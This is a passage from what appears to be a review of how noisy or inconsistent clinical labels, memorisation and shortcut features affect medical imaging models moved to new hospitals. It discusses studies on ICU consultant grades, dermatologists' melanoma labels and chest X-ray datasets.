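Here *k* is the number of nuisance features that the model uses, τ and *M* are the smallest and largest weights on them, γ measures how strongly the average shift opposes the weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and *C* is the highest score that any case gets at home. If τ, *M* and σ are 1, γ is 0.5 and *C* is 10, the chance of a miss is at least 12% with 25 nuisance features, at least 89% with 50, and more than 99.9% with 100.

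Flipped labels affect *k* and τ because a model that fits more wrong labels has to put more weight on more nuisance features. More data can make this worse, because at a fixed flip rate a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, larger training sets always improved accuracy at home, but with flipped labels they reduced accuracy after the shift.

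The result depends heavily on the assumed direction of the shift. In the simulations, accuracy at home and accuracy elsewhere moved in opposite directions when the shift was within about 45 degrees of the worst possible direction, and moved together again as the angle approached 90 degrees. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is almost always close to 90 degrees from any other, so a new scanner would usually have to change the images in an unlucky way to cause this much harm. Sanyal and colleagues reply that an exact right angle is very unlikely and that a slight misalignment is enough for their bound. They are right, but the bound is weak when γ is small.

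The theorem is also about decisions at a fixed cut-off. A shift that moved every patient's score by the same amount would not change how patients are ranked, so AUROC would stay the same. A new cut-off would correct the decisions. Only the part of the shift that varies between patients damages the ranking.

Sanyal and colleagues also tested trained networks on images. Among models trained on the same task, those that are more accurate at home are usually more accurate elsewhere too, so picking the best model at home is reasonable. The team checked whether this still holds when the networks have memorised wrong labels.

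They first used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the colour is a clue to the label. They trained networks to tell digits below five from the others until the networks fitted every label. In the test set for the new setting, the colour was a weaker clue. When few labels were flipped, the networks that were more accurate at home were also more accurate in the new setting, but when many were flipped, they were less accurate there.

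The larger experiment used satellite photographs in 30 categories, with a training set in which the region of the world was a clue to the category. The team replaced each label with a probability of 50% and trained more than 400 networks that had already learned from everyday photographs. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher accuracy at home tended to have lower accuracy elsewhere, whereas the relationship was positive among networks trained on clean labels. It was also positive, but weaker, among networks trained on the noisy labels that did not fit all of them because of early stopping, stronger penalties on the weights or a smaller size.

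So early stopping at least partly restores the usual relationship. The 50% flip rate is much higher than the 10% to 20% that clinicians' kappas suggest, although the right label is still the most common one if the errors are spread over 30 categories. Flipped labels did not reverse the relationship in these datasets without the shortcuts.

The timing is awkward for anyone who wants to stop early. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, flipped 25% of the labels in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. As training went on, accuracy in the styles used for training stayed level, while accuracy in a new style gradually fell and the network fitted more and more of the wrong labels. A developer who watched only the first curve would see no reason to stop. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A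 Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization*, show the same steady fitting of wrong labels. (The two papers share an author, so they aren't fully independent.)

Wrong test labels can also hide the damage, as they probably did with Jang's public X-rays. In *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, models that detected calculus (hardened plaque) on dental X-rays showed the full harm only when tested against accurate labels.

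Perfect fitting may be a problem even without wrong labels. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove that, in a simple case, no method that fits its training data perfectly can satisfy certain invariance conditions meant to make models behave the same way across settings. Their own method avoids the problem by not fitting the data perfectly.

### Shortcut features

Qiao and Low (2024) argue in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that flipped labels make a model more likely to rely on shortcut features, such as the metal token in Zech's X-rays. They compare two ways of fitting the same training data.

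Suppose there are 1,000 films, and the token agrees with the true diagnosis in 95% of them. One model uses the lungs, which always show the true diagnosis, and the other uses the token. Each model memorises the films whose labels don't match the feature it uses.

| Labels flipped | Films the lung model must memorise | Films the token model must memorise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
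| 20% | 200 | 230 | 30 |
| 40% | 400 | 410 | 10 |

With clean labels, the lung model has no films to memorise and the token model has 50. With 20% of labels flipped, the lung model has to memorise the 200 flipped films. The token model has to memorise 230, made up of the 190 flipped films where the token was right and the 40 unflipped films where it was wrong. The token model's excess therefore falls from 50 films to 30. In general, the excess is *n*(1 − γ)(1 − 2*r*), where *n* is the number of films, *r* is the share of labels flipped and γ is now the share of films in which the token is right.

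The token is easier to learn, and this advantage doesn't shrink as more labels are flipped. Qiao and Low measure difficulty by the size of the weights that a linear model needs. Standard training of such models tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, including those used for memorising. A model that relies on the token needs less weight to use its signal but more to memorise the examples that the signal gets wrong. Flipping labels reduces the extra weight needed for memorising and leaves the token's advantage the same, so at some flip rate the token model has the smaller weights overall and training tends to find it.

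A simulation by Qiao and Low supports this. They trained a model on 1,000 cases, and the shortcut was right in 99% of them. With clean labels, the model was almost perfect even on cases where the shortcut was wrong. As they flipped more labels, errors on those cases rose much faster than errors on cases where the shortcut was right.

In the same simulation, more data reduced all the errors. This result differs from Sanyal and colleagues' because the two teams changed different things in the new setting. Qiao and Low changed how often the shortcut was right, and a larger dataset contains more cases where the shortcut is wrong. Sanyal's simulation changed the nuisance features themselves, and a larger dataset leads the model to rely on them more. A hospital with a new scanner and a different mix of patients could change both, so we can't tell from the theory whether a model trained on a bigger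 noisy dataset would transfer better.

Qiao and Low also argue that label noise can occur without anyone making a mistake. If the input lacks the information needed for the diagnosis, even correct labels act as noise for the model. Pneumonias that show on CT but not on X-ray would have this effect in a perfectly labeled X-ray dataset.

They then flipped 10% of the labels in two sets of photographs. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background (water or land) is the shortcut. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the shortcut, because few of the blond people are men. The table gives accuracy in the group where each model did worst. V-REx is a training method that penalises differences in a model's performance between training settings. In the versions marked with a plus sign, the training methods have no information about which group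 an image belongs to, only about which of two mixed collections it came from.

| Photographs | Ordinary training, no flips | Ordinary training, 10% flipped | V-REx, no flips | V-REx, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 61.4% | 87.4% | 59.2% |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5% | 64.6% | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| CelebA | 88.1% | 63.1% | 89.3% | 60.2% |
| CelebA+ | 71.7% | 65.4% | 73.9% | 69.9% |

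With ordinary training, flipping 10% of labels lowered performance in the worst group by 6 to 25 percentage points. The same flip rate lowered AUROC by only 0.03 in the intensive-care experiment, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. In theory, V-REx should resist memorisation, and on coloured digits it did much better than ordinary training as the flip rate rose. On the photographs, neither V-REx nor the other methods that Qiao and Low tested had a consistent advantage.

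Their explanation is that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice. Networks pretrained on other images need fewer training steps, so they have less time to memorise. A real shortcut may also be no easier to learn than the true pattern. For example, someone's gender could be harder to recognise than blond hair.

### Tests on medical images

The experiments by Qiao and Low and by Sanyal and colleagues used digits, birds, faces, satellite photographs and other non-medical images. Medical images contain shortcuts besides metal tokens. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (2026), on moving chest X-ray models between hospitals, lists image compression and preprocessing among the differences between hospitals that a model can exploit. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) names artefacts of staining and sample collection in tissue slides.

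Accuracy can fall sharply at a new hospital even when no labels are flipped. In *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020), researchers shifted chest X-rays up or down so that the position matched the diagnosis at the source hospitals. Ordinary training reached about 80% accuracy on the source hospitals' images but 55.1% on a target collection where position didn't match the diagnosis. The best alternative method scored 8 points higher on that target, but different methods did best on another target.

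Training methods designed for new settings help less with natural differences between hospitals than with artificial ones. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compared eight such methods and found no consistent improvement over ordinary training on chest X-rays, except in some cases where the researchers had planted a shortcut. Qiao and Low found nearly the same pattern with flipped labels, as the methods worked on coloured digits but not on ordinary photographs.

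Lu and Wang split 5,698 images of skin lesions into four age groups, flipped 25% of the training labels and tested each model on an age group it had not seen. They did the same with 6,600 CT images of organs, but trained on two viewing angles and tested on a third. Ordinary training averaged 65.9% accuracy on the skin lesions and 69.3% on the organs. Six methods designed for new settings all did slightly worse, at 64.2% to 65.3% on the skin lesions and 66.6% to 68.8% on the organs. A better-tuned version of ordinary training beat all six.

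These results don't show how much the flips hurt performance in a new setting, because there are no scores for unflipped labels to compare with. Changing the age group or viewing angle is also a milder shift in some ways than moving to a new hospital, since the skin images come from one collection and the CT images are slices of the same kind of scan.

Even the non-medical results vary between experiments. On VLCS, a set of photographs from four sources, Lu and Wang found that flipping 25% of the labels did almost no harm. Qiao and Low found that raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 25% on the same set lowered the accuracy of GroupDRO, a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group, by about 4 points. At 25%, GroupDRO scored 71.2% in Qiao and Low's experiment and 77.3% in Lu and Wang's. This gap is larger than the differences between most of the methods in either paper.

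## What changes when the wrong labels come from real clinicians?

Random label flips reproduce the number of errors that clinicians make but not the pattern. A consultant who hesitates to call any patient stable repeatedly makes the same kind of error, and a model can learn it. Sylolypavan and colleagues used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants in Glasgow to test how such habits affect models moved to new clinical settings.

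### Eleven consultants and one set of patients

The team drew 60 hourly patient records at random from the 80,291 held by the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital. Each record had six values: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline (drugs that support the circulation), the share of oxygen in the air the patient was breathing, blood oxygen level, blood pressure and heart rate. Every consultant graded all 60 records from A, for a fairly stable patient, to E, for severe cardiovascular instability. The team then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each consultant's grades, producing 11 models that differed only in who had labelled the records.

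The test data came from HiRID, a database of intensive-care stays at Bern University Hospital in Switzerland. Sylolypavan and colleagues preferred it to MIMIC-III, a Boston database, because its patients were more like Glasgow's. Patients were receiving adrenaline or noradrenaline in 40% of the Glasgow records, compared with 31.5% of admissions in Bern and 5.9% in Boston. HiRID has no A to E grades, so the team used patients' outcomes instead. It took 2,600 records from the last hour of a stay and counted A as correct for the half whose patients left intensive care alive and E for the half whose patients died.

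The models graded these patients very differently. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Fleiss' kappa for all 11 models was 0.236, compared with 0.383 in internal validation on Glasgow data. Among these patients, it was 0.174 for those who were discharged and 0.267 for those who died. The team thinks this suggests that clinicians agree more about impending death than about discharge, but warns that the models had few E grades from the consultants to learn from.

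Some of the disagreement clearly came from the consultants' habits. The models of consultants C2 and C8 each reproduced their own consultant's grades well, so both consultants graded consistently but used the scale differently.

| | Grade C, Glasgow records | Grade C, model in Bern | Grade E, Glasgow records | Grade E, model in Bern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant C2 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
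| Consultant C8 | 36.7% | 12.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

C8 had given an E to only one of the 60 patients. C8's model gave an E to about 39 of the 2,600 patients in Bern, so it identified at most 3% of the 1,300 deaths. The consultants also relied on different measurements when deciding on an A, with noradrenaline mattering most to C4 and the oxygen share to C2.

It is harder to say how much of the low kappa is due to habits. Nobody grades 60 records identically twice, and forests trained on two gradings by the same consultant would also disagree somewhat. Each consultant graded each record only once, so the study has no baseline for that disagreement. A later review, *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, cites the study as showing systematic inconsistency among experts. That description fits C2 and C8, but the overall kappa also reflects slips and the instability of models trained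 on 60 cases.

### The majority vote and "learnability"

When experts disagree, developers often train on the majority's label. Sylolypavan and colleagues did this with all 11 consultants, and the resulting model had a micro-averaged F1 of 0.254 in Bern, which here means it classified 25.4% of patients correctly. When they took the majority vote of only those consultants whose grades a random forest could reproduce well, the resulting model scored 0.438 and beat almost all of the single-consultant models.

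They call the selection criterion learnability. They trained a forest on four-fifths of a consultant's records, predicted the grades of the rest, and rotated until every record had a prediction. Learnability is the share of predictions that matched the consultant's own grades. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, and the cut-off for the selective vote was 0.7.

A random forest can learn a consultant's grades if the consultant applies a steady rule but not if the grading is erratic, so leaving out erratic graders should remove noise. But learnability doesn't show whether the rule is a good one, since a consultant who gave every patient a B would have a perfect score. A low score doesn't prove carelessness either, because 60 records may be too few for a forest to learn a complicated but sensible rule. Anonymous records made it impossible to check the grades against what happened to the Glasgow patients.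 With 60 records, a score near 0.7 also has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance partly decided which consultants got a vote.

The same gap affects work on sleep, where technicians assign a stage to each 30 seconds of a night's recording. In *Personalized Scorer Modeling*, Hoseini, Baseri and colleagues (2026) trained one random forest per technician and used its errors to estimate how reliable that technician was for each stage. However, a forest's errors in imitating a technician may not resemble the technician's own errors in staging sleep. The labels derived this way gave the highest accuracy, 86.1% on healthy sleepers compared with 83.6% for the best single technician's labels. But each model was scored against the same kind of labels it had learned from, so the gain shows that the new labels are easier to learn, not necessarily that they are more correct.

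The improvement from 0.254 to 0.438 in Bern is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that gave every patient an A would have scored 0.50. The test counted B, C and D as wrong for every patient, so a model's score depended heavily on how often it used the two ends of the scale. Consultant C1's model was right about 337 discharges and 229 deaths, which gave it a score of 0.22, while picking one of the five grades at random would score 0.20. The consultants with high learnability included C2 and C4, whose models correctly identified the most discharges, so the selective vote may have scored higher because it produced more As.

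A second experiment also favoured the selective vote. The team took five hourly records for each of 1,064 Bern patients, graded them with decision trees, and averaged the grades, giving the last hours more weight. Under strict cut-offs, where only an unbroken run of As counted as a discharge, the selective vote again did much better than the full vote. Under lenient cut-offs, where an average of C or better counted as a discharge and D or worse as a death, all the consultants' models improved and the selective vote was only slightly ahead.

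| Test in Bern | Correlation between learnability and score | 95% interval for 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Single records | 0.51 | −0.13 to 0.85 |
| Five hours, strict cut-offs | 0.64 | 0.07 to 0.90 |
| Five hours, lenient cut-offs | −0.51 | −0.85 to 0.13 |

The confidence intervals, calculated with the standard formula for a correlation, are too wide to support much, and the sign of the correlation depends on the scoring rule. Sylolypavan and colleagues use these correlations to argue that there may be no "super expert" whose labels are best everywhere. They had no record of which consultants were senior, so they used learnability as a proxy for expertise, which is a poor one.

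The models' scores fell from 0.50–0.77 in Glasgow to mostly below 0.44 in Bern, but this drop does not show the effect of the move alone, because the two scores measure different things. In Glasgow a model had to match its consultant's grade, while in Bern it had to match whether the patient was discharged or died. The last hour of a stay may also be a bad time to judge severity, because doctors sometimes stop the drugs that indicate a grade of E once a patient is certain to die. In further models trained to predict the outcome from the five hourly grades, the grade from five hours before the end of the stay usually had the most influence and the one from the last hour the least.

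The study shows that which clinician labels the training data can change a model's prediction for the same patient in another country. It doesn't measure how much clinicians' disagreement reduces accuracy at a new hospital, and its case for learnability is weak.

### Dermatologists' labels and biopsy results

In skin cancer, a biopsy can show which labels were wrong. Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, used 804 photographs of biopsied lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles. Dermatologists at nine German university hospitals had classified the photographs, with about 21 judging each one. The majority vote mislabeled 141 of the 402 melanomas as moles and 136 of the 402 moles as melanomas, so 34% of the majority labels were wrong.

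The team took a 50-layer network pretrained on everyday photographs and trained it on either the majority's labels or the biopsy results. They tested each version against both sets of labels on 384 of the images and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Training labels | Accuracy against dermatologists' labels | Accuracy against biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority | 75.0% | 64.2% |
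| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

Judged against biopsy results, the network trained on dermatologists' labels was about as accurate as the dermatologists, who were right on 65.1% of the test images. Its balance of errors was also similar. The network correctly identified 70% of melanomas and 59% of moles, compared with 72% and 59% for the dermatologists.

If the dermatologists' mistakes had been random flips, even a network that diagnosed every lesion correctly would have matched only 65.1% of their labels. The network matched 75.0% because it could predict many of their mistakes from the picture.

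The accuracies are enough to work out how many. The majority was right on 250 of the test images and wrong on 134. Let *a* be the share of the 250 on which the network agreed with the dermatologists, and *b* the share of the 134 on which it repeated their mistake. With only two possible diagnoses, disagreeing with a wrong one means agreeing with the biopsy, so

0.651*a* + 0.349*b* = 0.750 (agreement with the dermatologists)

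0.651*a* + 0.349(1 − *b*) = 0.642 (agreement with the biopsy).

This gives *a* = 0.80 and *b* = 0.65. For the network trained on biopsy results, the same calculation gives *a* = 0.79 and *b* = 0.37. The choice of labels made almost no difference on lesions that the dermatologists had diagnosed correctly. On the lesions they had got wrong, training on their labels instead of biopsy results raised the share of repeated mistakes from 37% to 65%.

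Hekler and colleagues conclude that deep learning for skin cancer is highly sensitive to label noise. They didn't vary the amount of noise or compare it with random flips, which might have done as much damage here. By the (1 − 2*r*)² rule, randomly flipping 34.5% of 804 labels leaves about as much information as 77 correctly labelled images. With more images, a network could recover from random flips, but if it were trained on the dermatologists' labels, it would learn their mistakes more precisely.

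The experiment has other limits. Biopsied lesions are harder to classify than a dermatologist's usual cases, which probably inflates the error rate. The team tried only one type of network and didn't test whether a network trained on one hospital's patients worked on another's.

*Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* (Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues, 2022) addressed the worry about the type of network by training four different networks on MRI scans of 75 men who then had their prostates removed. The labels were either radiologists' outlines of tumours on the scan or outlines from the removed tissue. The radiologists had missed some cancers, and their outlines covered about 68% of the tumour volume that pathology showed. Networks trained on the radiologists' outlines did worse than networks trained on the pathology outlines. The tests covered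 40 more surgical patients and 275 men who had only had biopsies. The biopsy group included only men with a lesion that a radiologist had flagged, so testing on it would rarely penalise a network for missing tumours that radiologists overlook. All the patients came from Stanford.

An AI assistant can also look more useful than it is when its training and test labels come from the same source. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without advice from a network trained on a public dataset's labels. The advice raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against those same labels.

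A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the films without seeing the original labels. Of the 25 films labelled normal, they graded 14 as doubtful and 5 as diseased. Of the 25 labelled diseased, they graded 9 as doubtful and none as normal. On the 27 films they graded as normal or diseased, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with the advice, but the increase was not statistically significant.

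This is suggestive at best. The odds ratios for the two gains were close (1.23 and 1.16), so the smaller number of films may explain the loss of significance. The new panel also graded more severely overall and had a kappa of only 0.38 on the yes-or-no question, so its verdicts may reflect a different threshold rather than a correction. *Automated Classification of Circulating Tumor Cells and the Impact of Interobsever Variability* (Svensson, Hübler and Figge, 2015) also found that observers' uncertain labels limited the performance of two classifiers most when those labels were in the test set.

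### Slips, habits and shared mistakes

C2 and C8 in the Glasgow results each had a personal labeling habit, whereas the dermatologists' remaining errors in the skin-cancer results were mostly shared, because a vote of about 21 people should cancel most individual errors.

Clinicians' labeling habits often differ in where they draw the line for a diagnosis. Premature babies can develop abnormal blood vessels in the retina, and doctors decide on treatment partly by whether the vessels are twisted and swollen enough to count as "plus disease". According to *SmartPlus*, experts disagree about this mainly because they use different cut-points on a continuous scale.

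Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, the right cut-point is 50, and one expert uses 56. Slips make that expert's labels inconsistent near 56. As a model is trained on more of the expert's patients, its cut-point gets closer to 56, not 50. If experts' cut-points typically differ from 50 by 6 points, in either direction, a model trained on the labels of *k* experts ends up off by roughly 6/√*k*. With 11 experts this is 1.8 points, whether each labelled 60 patients or 60,000. If the whole profession tends to use 56, adding experts doesn't remove the 6-point error either.

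| Source of error | Effect of more patients | Effect of more readers | Effect of an independent test such as a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Averages out | Averages out | Removes it |
| One reader's habit | Stays | Averages out | Removes it |
| A mistake that most readers make | Stays | Stays | Removes it |

Random flips are like slips, so flipping experiments measure the kind of error that a bigger dataset cures. (An independent test has errors of its own, but they should be different ones.)

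If a clinician's labelling habit only moves the cut-off, the ranking of patients stays the same, so a hospital can correct for the habit by setting a new cut-off. In *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (Campi, Tondo and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked healthy organoids, which are tiny tumours grown in a dish from patients' cells. One expert marked about 60 per image and the other about 40. Detectors trained on either expert's marks had almost the same average precision, a ranking measure (0.44 and 0.45), on 20 images that the experts had labelled together.

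Other habits change the ranking of patients. C4 looked first at noradrenaline and C2 at oxygen, so they ranked patients differently, and adjusting the cut-off can't make the two rankings match. The dermatologists' errors also changed the ranking, placing some harmless moles above some melanomas. *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) describes a model that estimates each annotator's constant bias separately from their variability, but leaves biases that depend on the image to future work.

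### Tests at other hospitals

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Glasgow design, with one model per clinician and a test at another hospital. The closest is *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy*, in which Avram, Shwartz and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 3,883 retinal scans that three graders in Jerusalem had checked for an advanced form of tissue loss. Its AUROC was 0.97 on held-out scans from Jerusalem and 0.88 on 964 scans from Houston, which a different team had graded.

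The Jerusalem graders then regraded 200 of the Houston scans, and the two teams agreed with a kappa of 0.65. The network agreed about equally with both teams (0.57 and 0.56), though it should have agreed more with the Jerusalem graders if it had learned habits peculiar to them. Another network, trained on labels from graders with the same certification as Houston's, also had no advantage in Houston. It scored 0.85 on the type of patient it was built for, compared with 0.87 for the Jerusalem network.

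This is evidence against the idea that models always inherit their graders' quirks, but it is consistent with the cut-point arithmetic. The graders in both cities followed the same published definition and the Jerusalem labels came from three people, so the network had less of a habit to inherit. The test was also not very sensitive. The 95% intervals for the two kappas run from about 0.42 to about 0.70, and the network's own mistakes on unfamiliar scans could hide a modest preference for one team. The test could not detect errors that both teams make.

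Fiorillo, Pedroncelli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-scored sleep databases* that most automated sleep-scoring systems learn from a single scorer, whose subjective judgement passes into the model. *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* compares a model with two human scorers on 31 recordings. The model's kappa was 0.59 with the original scorer and 0.58 with a new scorer who had not seen the earlier results. The two scorers had a kappa of 0.54 with each other. But the researchers had chosen 21 of the recordings because the model and the original scorer agreed poorly on them. This lowered the model's kappa with the original scorer, so the similar kappas don't show that the model hadn't learned that scorer's habits.

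Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues (2025), in *SLEEPYLAND*, trained networks on up to 27,494 recordings from many studies, and so from many scorers. They tested the combined networks on 80 recordings from elsewhere, each scored by five experts. Against the experts' consensus, the networks had an average F1 across the sleep stages of 85.2% for healthy sleepers and 80.2% for patients with sleep apnoea. The best individual experts reached 80.8% and 75.9%. A network trained on a single study did badly on nearly all the others. This would be expected if scorers' personal habits cancel out when many are combined, but the single study also had its own patients and recording equipment, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of the scorers.

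## Does a model fail at a new hospital because the patients differ or because the labels do?

A model that has learned hospital A's labelling convention will appear to make errors at hospital B when B uses a different convention, even if the patients and scanners are identical. Whether hospital B can correct this depends on how the two conventions differ.

Suppose hospitals A and B each have the same 1,000 chest X-rays, and B follows one of two rules.

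| Films | Number | A's label | B's label, stricter rule | B's label, different rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious pneumonia | 60 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Faint shadow at the base of a lung | 100 | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | No pneumonia |
| Faint haze near the heart | 40 | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Clear | 800 | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | No pneumonia |

A model that reproduces A's labels flags 160 films. Under B's stricter rule, only 60 of them have pneumonia, so the share of correct flags falls from 100% to 37.5%. B can easily fix this by raising the cut-off if the model gives obvious films higher scores than faint ones.

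Under the different rule, B's radiologists read the basal shadows as collapsed lung and the haze as pneumonia. The model still gets 37.5% of its flags right, but it now misses 40 of B's 100 pneumonias, and its AUROC falls from 1.00 to about 0.75. Changing the cut-off cannot fix this, because the model ranks the 100 shadows, which B labels negative for pneumonia, above the 40 hazy films, which B labels positive. A validation study at B would find that the model performs badly, and from the score alone nobody could tell whether the cause was the labelling rule or the model's reliance on a shortcut such as a metal token.

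### The case for labels

In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue that differences like these are the main reason chest X-ray models transfer badly. They trained networks on each of four collections, with over 200,000 films in all: the NIH collection, PadChest (Alicante, Spain), CheXpert (Stanford) and MIMIC-CXR (Boston). They tested the networks on the other collections, on a small collection from Indiana and on two sets of NIH films that other readers had relabelled. They matched 18 findings across the collections.

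Models transferred best for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), oedema (fluid in the lungs) and effusion (fluid around them). Transfer was reasonable for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), consolidation, emphysema, hernia and lung opacity. It was worst for infiltration, a vague word for hazy areas, with results inverted between NIH and PadChest. For pneumonia, the NIH model did poorly, and the other models did poorly on NIH films but well elsewhere.

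The argument for blaming the labels is that a change of scanner or patients should affect every finding to some degree, yet more than half transferred well. The pneumonia result fits this, since the same NIH films caused no such trouble for enlarged hearts and effusions. Scarce examples can't be the whole explanation either, because the NIH data contained even fewer films with oedema (82) than with pneumonia (168). But pneumonia can be subtle, unlike an enlarged heart, and a new scanner could blur subtle findings without affecting obvious ones, especially as the team had shrunk every film to 224 × 224 pixels.

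Accurate models also disagreed with each other. Networks trained on the same collection from different random starting points agreed with kappas of 0.75 to 0.86. Networks from different collections often agreed much less, even on findings for which both ranked patients well. The NIH model, for example, disagreed with the others about cardiomegaly but still scored well on most test sets. This is possible because kappa can be low for rare conditions even when both raters are fairly accurate. The disagreement shows that the training collection affects which patients a model gets wrong, but collections differ in both images and labels, so this doesn't establish which is responsible.

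Cohen and colleagues came closer to separating the two causes in a further experiment. They trained one network with a separate output for each finding in each collection, and penalised differences between the outputs for the same finding. The outputs for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening still differed between collections, so the network apparently needed a different rule in each collection to match the labels there.

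The relabelled NIH films are the most direct evidence. The original labels matched the new ones poorly, with an F1 as low as 10% for pneumonia. That figure overstates the number of mistakes, because the readers of one relabelled set marked any lung opacity and the comparison counted every opacity as pneumonia. But using a broader or narrower definition of pneumonia is itself the kind of label difference that could make a model fail at a new hospital.

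The team recommends naming each output after its source, as in "NIH pneumonia". They also advise against fine-tuning on a hospital's own data, since this may teach the model local biases. That advice makes sense if the aim is to detect disease, but a hospital that wants a model to follow its own reporting rules would fine-tune on its own data.

### Four collections, five years later

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* repeats the comparison on the same four large collections with seven network types and six labels, using only films taken from back to front. The table gives the AUROC of the network that did best on three of the four home collections.

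| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on PadChest | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.921 | 0.723 | 0.516 | 0.652 |
| PadChest | 0.814 | 0.944 | 0.646 | 0.578 |
| CheXpert | 0.550 | 0.766 | 0.848 | 0.561 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.478 | 0.490 | 0.501 | 0.879 |

PadChest networks of every type lost more than 0.5 in AUPRC on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which left several at the chance level of about 0.17. At the cut-offs chosen on their original datasets, most models flagged nearly every patient. One NIH model had a specificity of 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR, so it raised false alarms for almost every healthy patient but did not miss the sick ones. The paper's text gives this figure as the sensitivity, but its table lists it as the specificity, which must be correct because a sensitivity that low could not produce the reported F1 of 0.286.

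Differences in labels don't explain this pattern well. The same program labelled MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from English-language reports, so their labelling conventions should be relatively close, yet the MIMIC-CXR model did no better than guessing on CheXpert. The PadChest model, whose labels came from Spanish reports, did far better on NIH.

These results may be unreliable, though. The study used a single random seed, and its networks trained on MIMIC-CXR scored from 0.485 to 0.860 on PadChest. Its models moved from NIH to CheXpert had an AUROC of 0.516, while other groups have exceeded 0.80 on the same transfer. A model that can't recognise effusions or enlarged hearts in Stanford's X-rays probably has a training problem that neither labels nor patients explain.

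Two radiologists each reviewed 120 films from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 per label in each dataset. They agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. For films labelled "pneumonia", agreement was between 15% and 45%. When a radiologist rejected a label, the original report was consistent with the radiologist's reading more than four-fifths of the time. Many of the errors therefore came from the labelling software, which sometimes recorded "no evidence of pneumonia" as pneumonia.

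This supports the 2020 claim that the labels are poor but changes the explanation. Cohen and colleagues thought better software would not help much, because two programs run on the MIMIC-CXR reports disagreed on at most 2.6% of labels for any finding. But two programs can agree because they make the same mistakes. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the films, so even perfect software would leave some of the problem. Neither study scored its transferred models before and after correcting the new hospital's labels, so neither shows how much of the loss the labels caused.

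### The case for patients and equipment

Another possible explanation is that the images and patients differ at the new hospital, so the model would fail even if everyone used the same labels. Zech's network could identify the hospital from the film alone, and a network in the 2025 study sorted films into the four collections almost perfectly. These results show that models could use such signals, but they don't establish whether models do.

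*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) gives some evidence that the handling of images matters. The team trained small image networks on NIH labels for seven findings and tested them on CheXpert. Networks pretrained on everyday photographs scored 0.82 when only the last layer was trained and 0.85 when the last block was trained too. Networks pretrained on unlabelled chest X-rays scored 0.87 and 0.88, respectively. The training and test labels were the same for both kinds of network, so better labels can't explain the gain. The team reports no scores on NIH films, so the loss from moving is unknown, and it reports no repeated runs.

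That test used only images. In the vision-language part, models learned to match PadChest films with their reports, then had to find the right entry for each Indiana film among 6,800. The right entry was in their top ten about 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.15% by chance. The models also did very badly on PadChest itself, so we can learn little about transfer from this result.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested NIH models on films labelled by panels of radiologists. One network's AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, though the two comparisons cover different findings. The team thinks the rise reflects cleaner labels, which seems likely, but case mix may have helped too. All the Hanoi films were standard back-to-front views of adults, while 38%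 of the NIH test films were front-to-back, the usual view from a portable machine.

The model's cut-offs transferred much worse than its rankings. Sensitivity for oedema at Stanford fell from 42% to under 1%, although the model still ranked those films with an AUROC of 0.83. A change in prevalence can't explain this by itself, because sensitivity is measured only in patients who have the condition. Either the Stanford panel's labels included milder oedema than the labels from the NIH reports, or the films differed in a way that lowered the model's scores. A new cut-off would help in both cases, so a hospital can fix the problem without knowing the cause.

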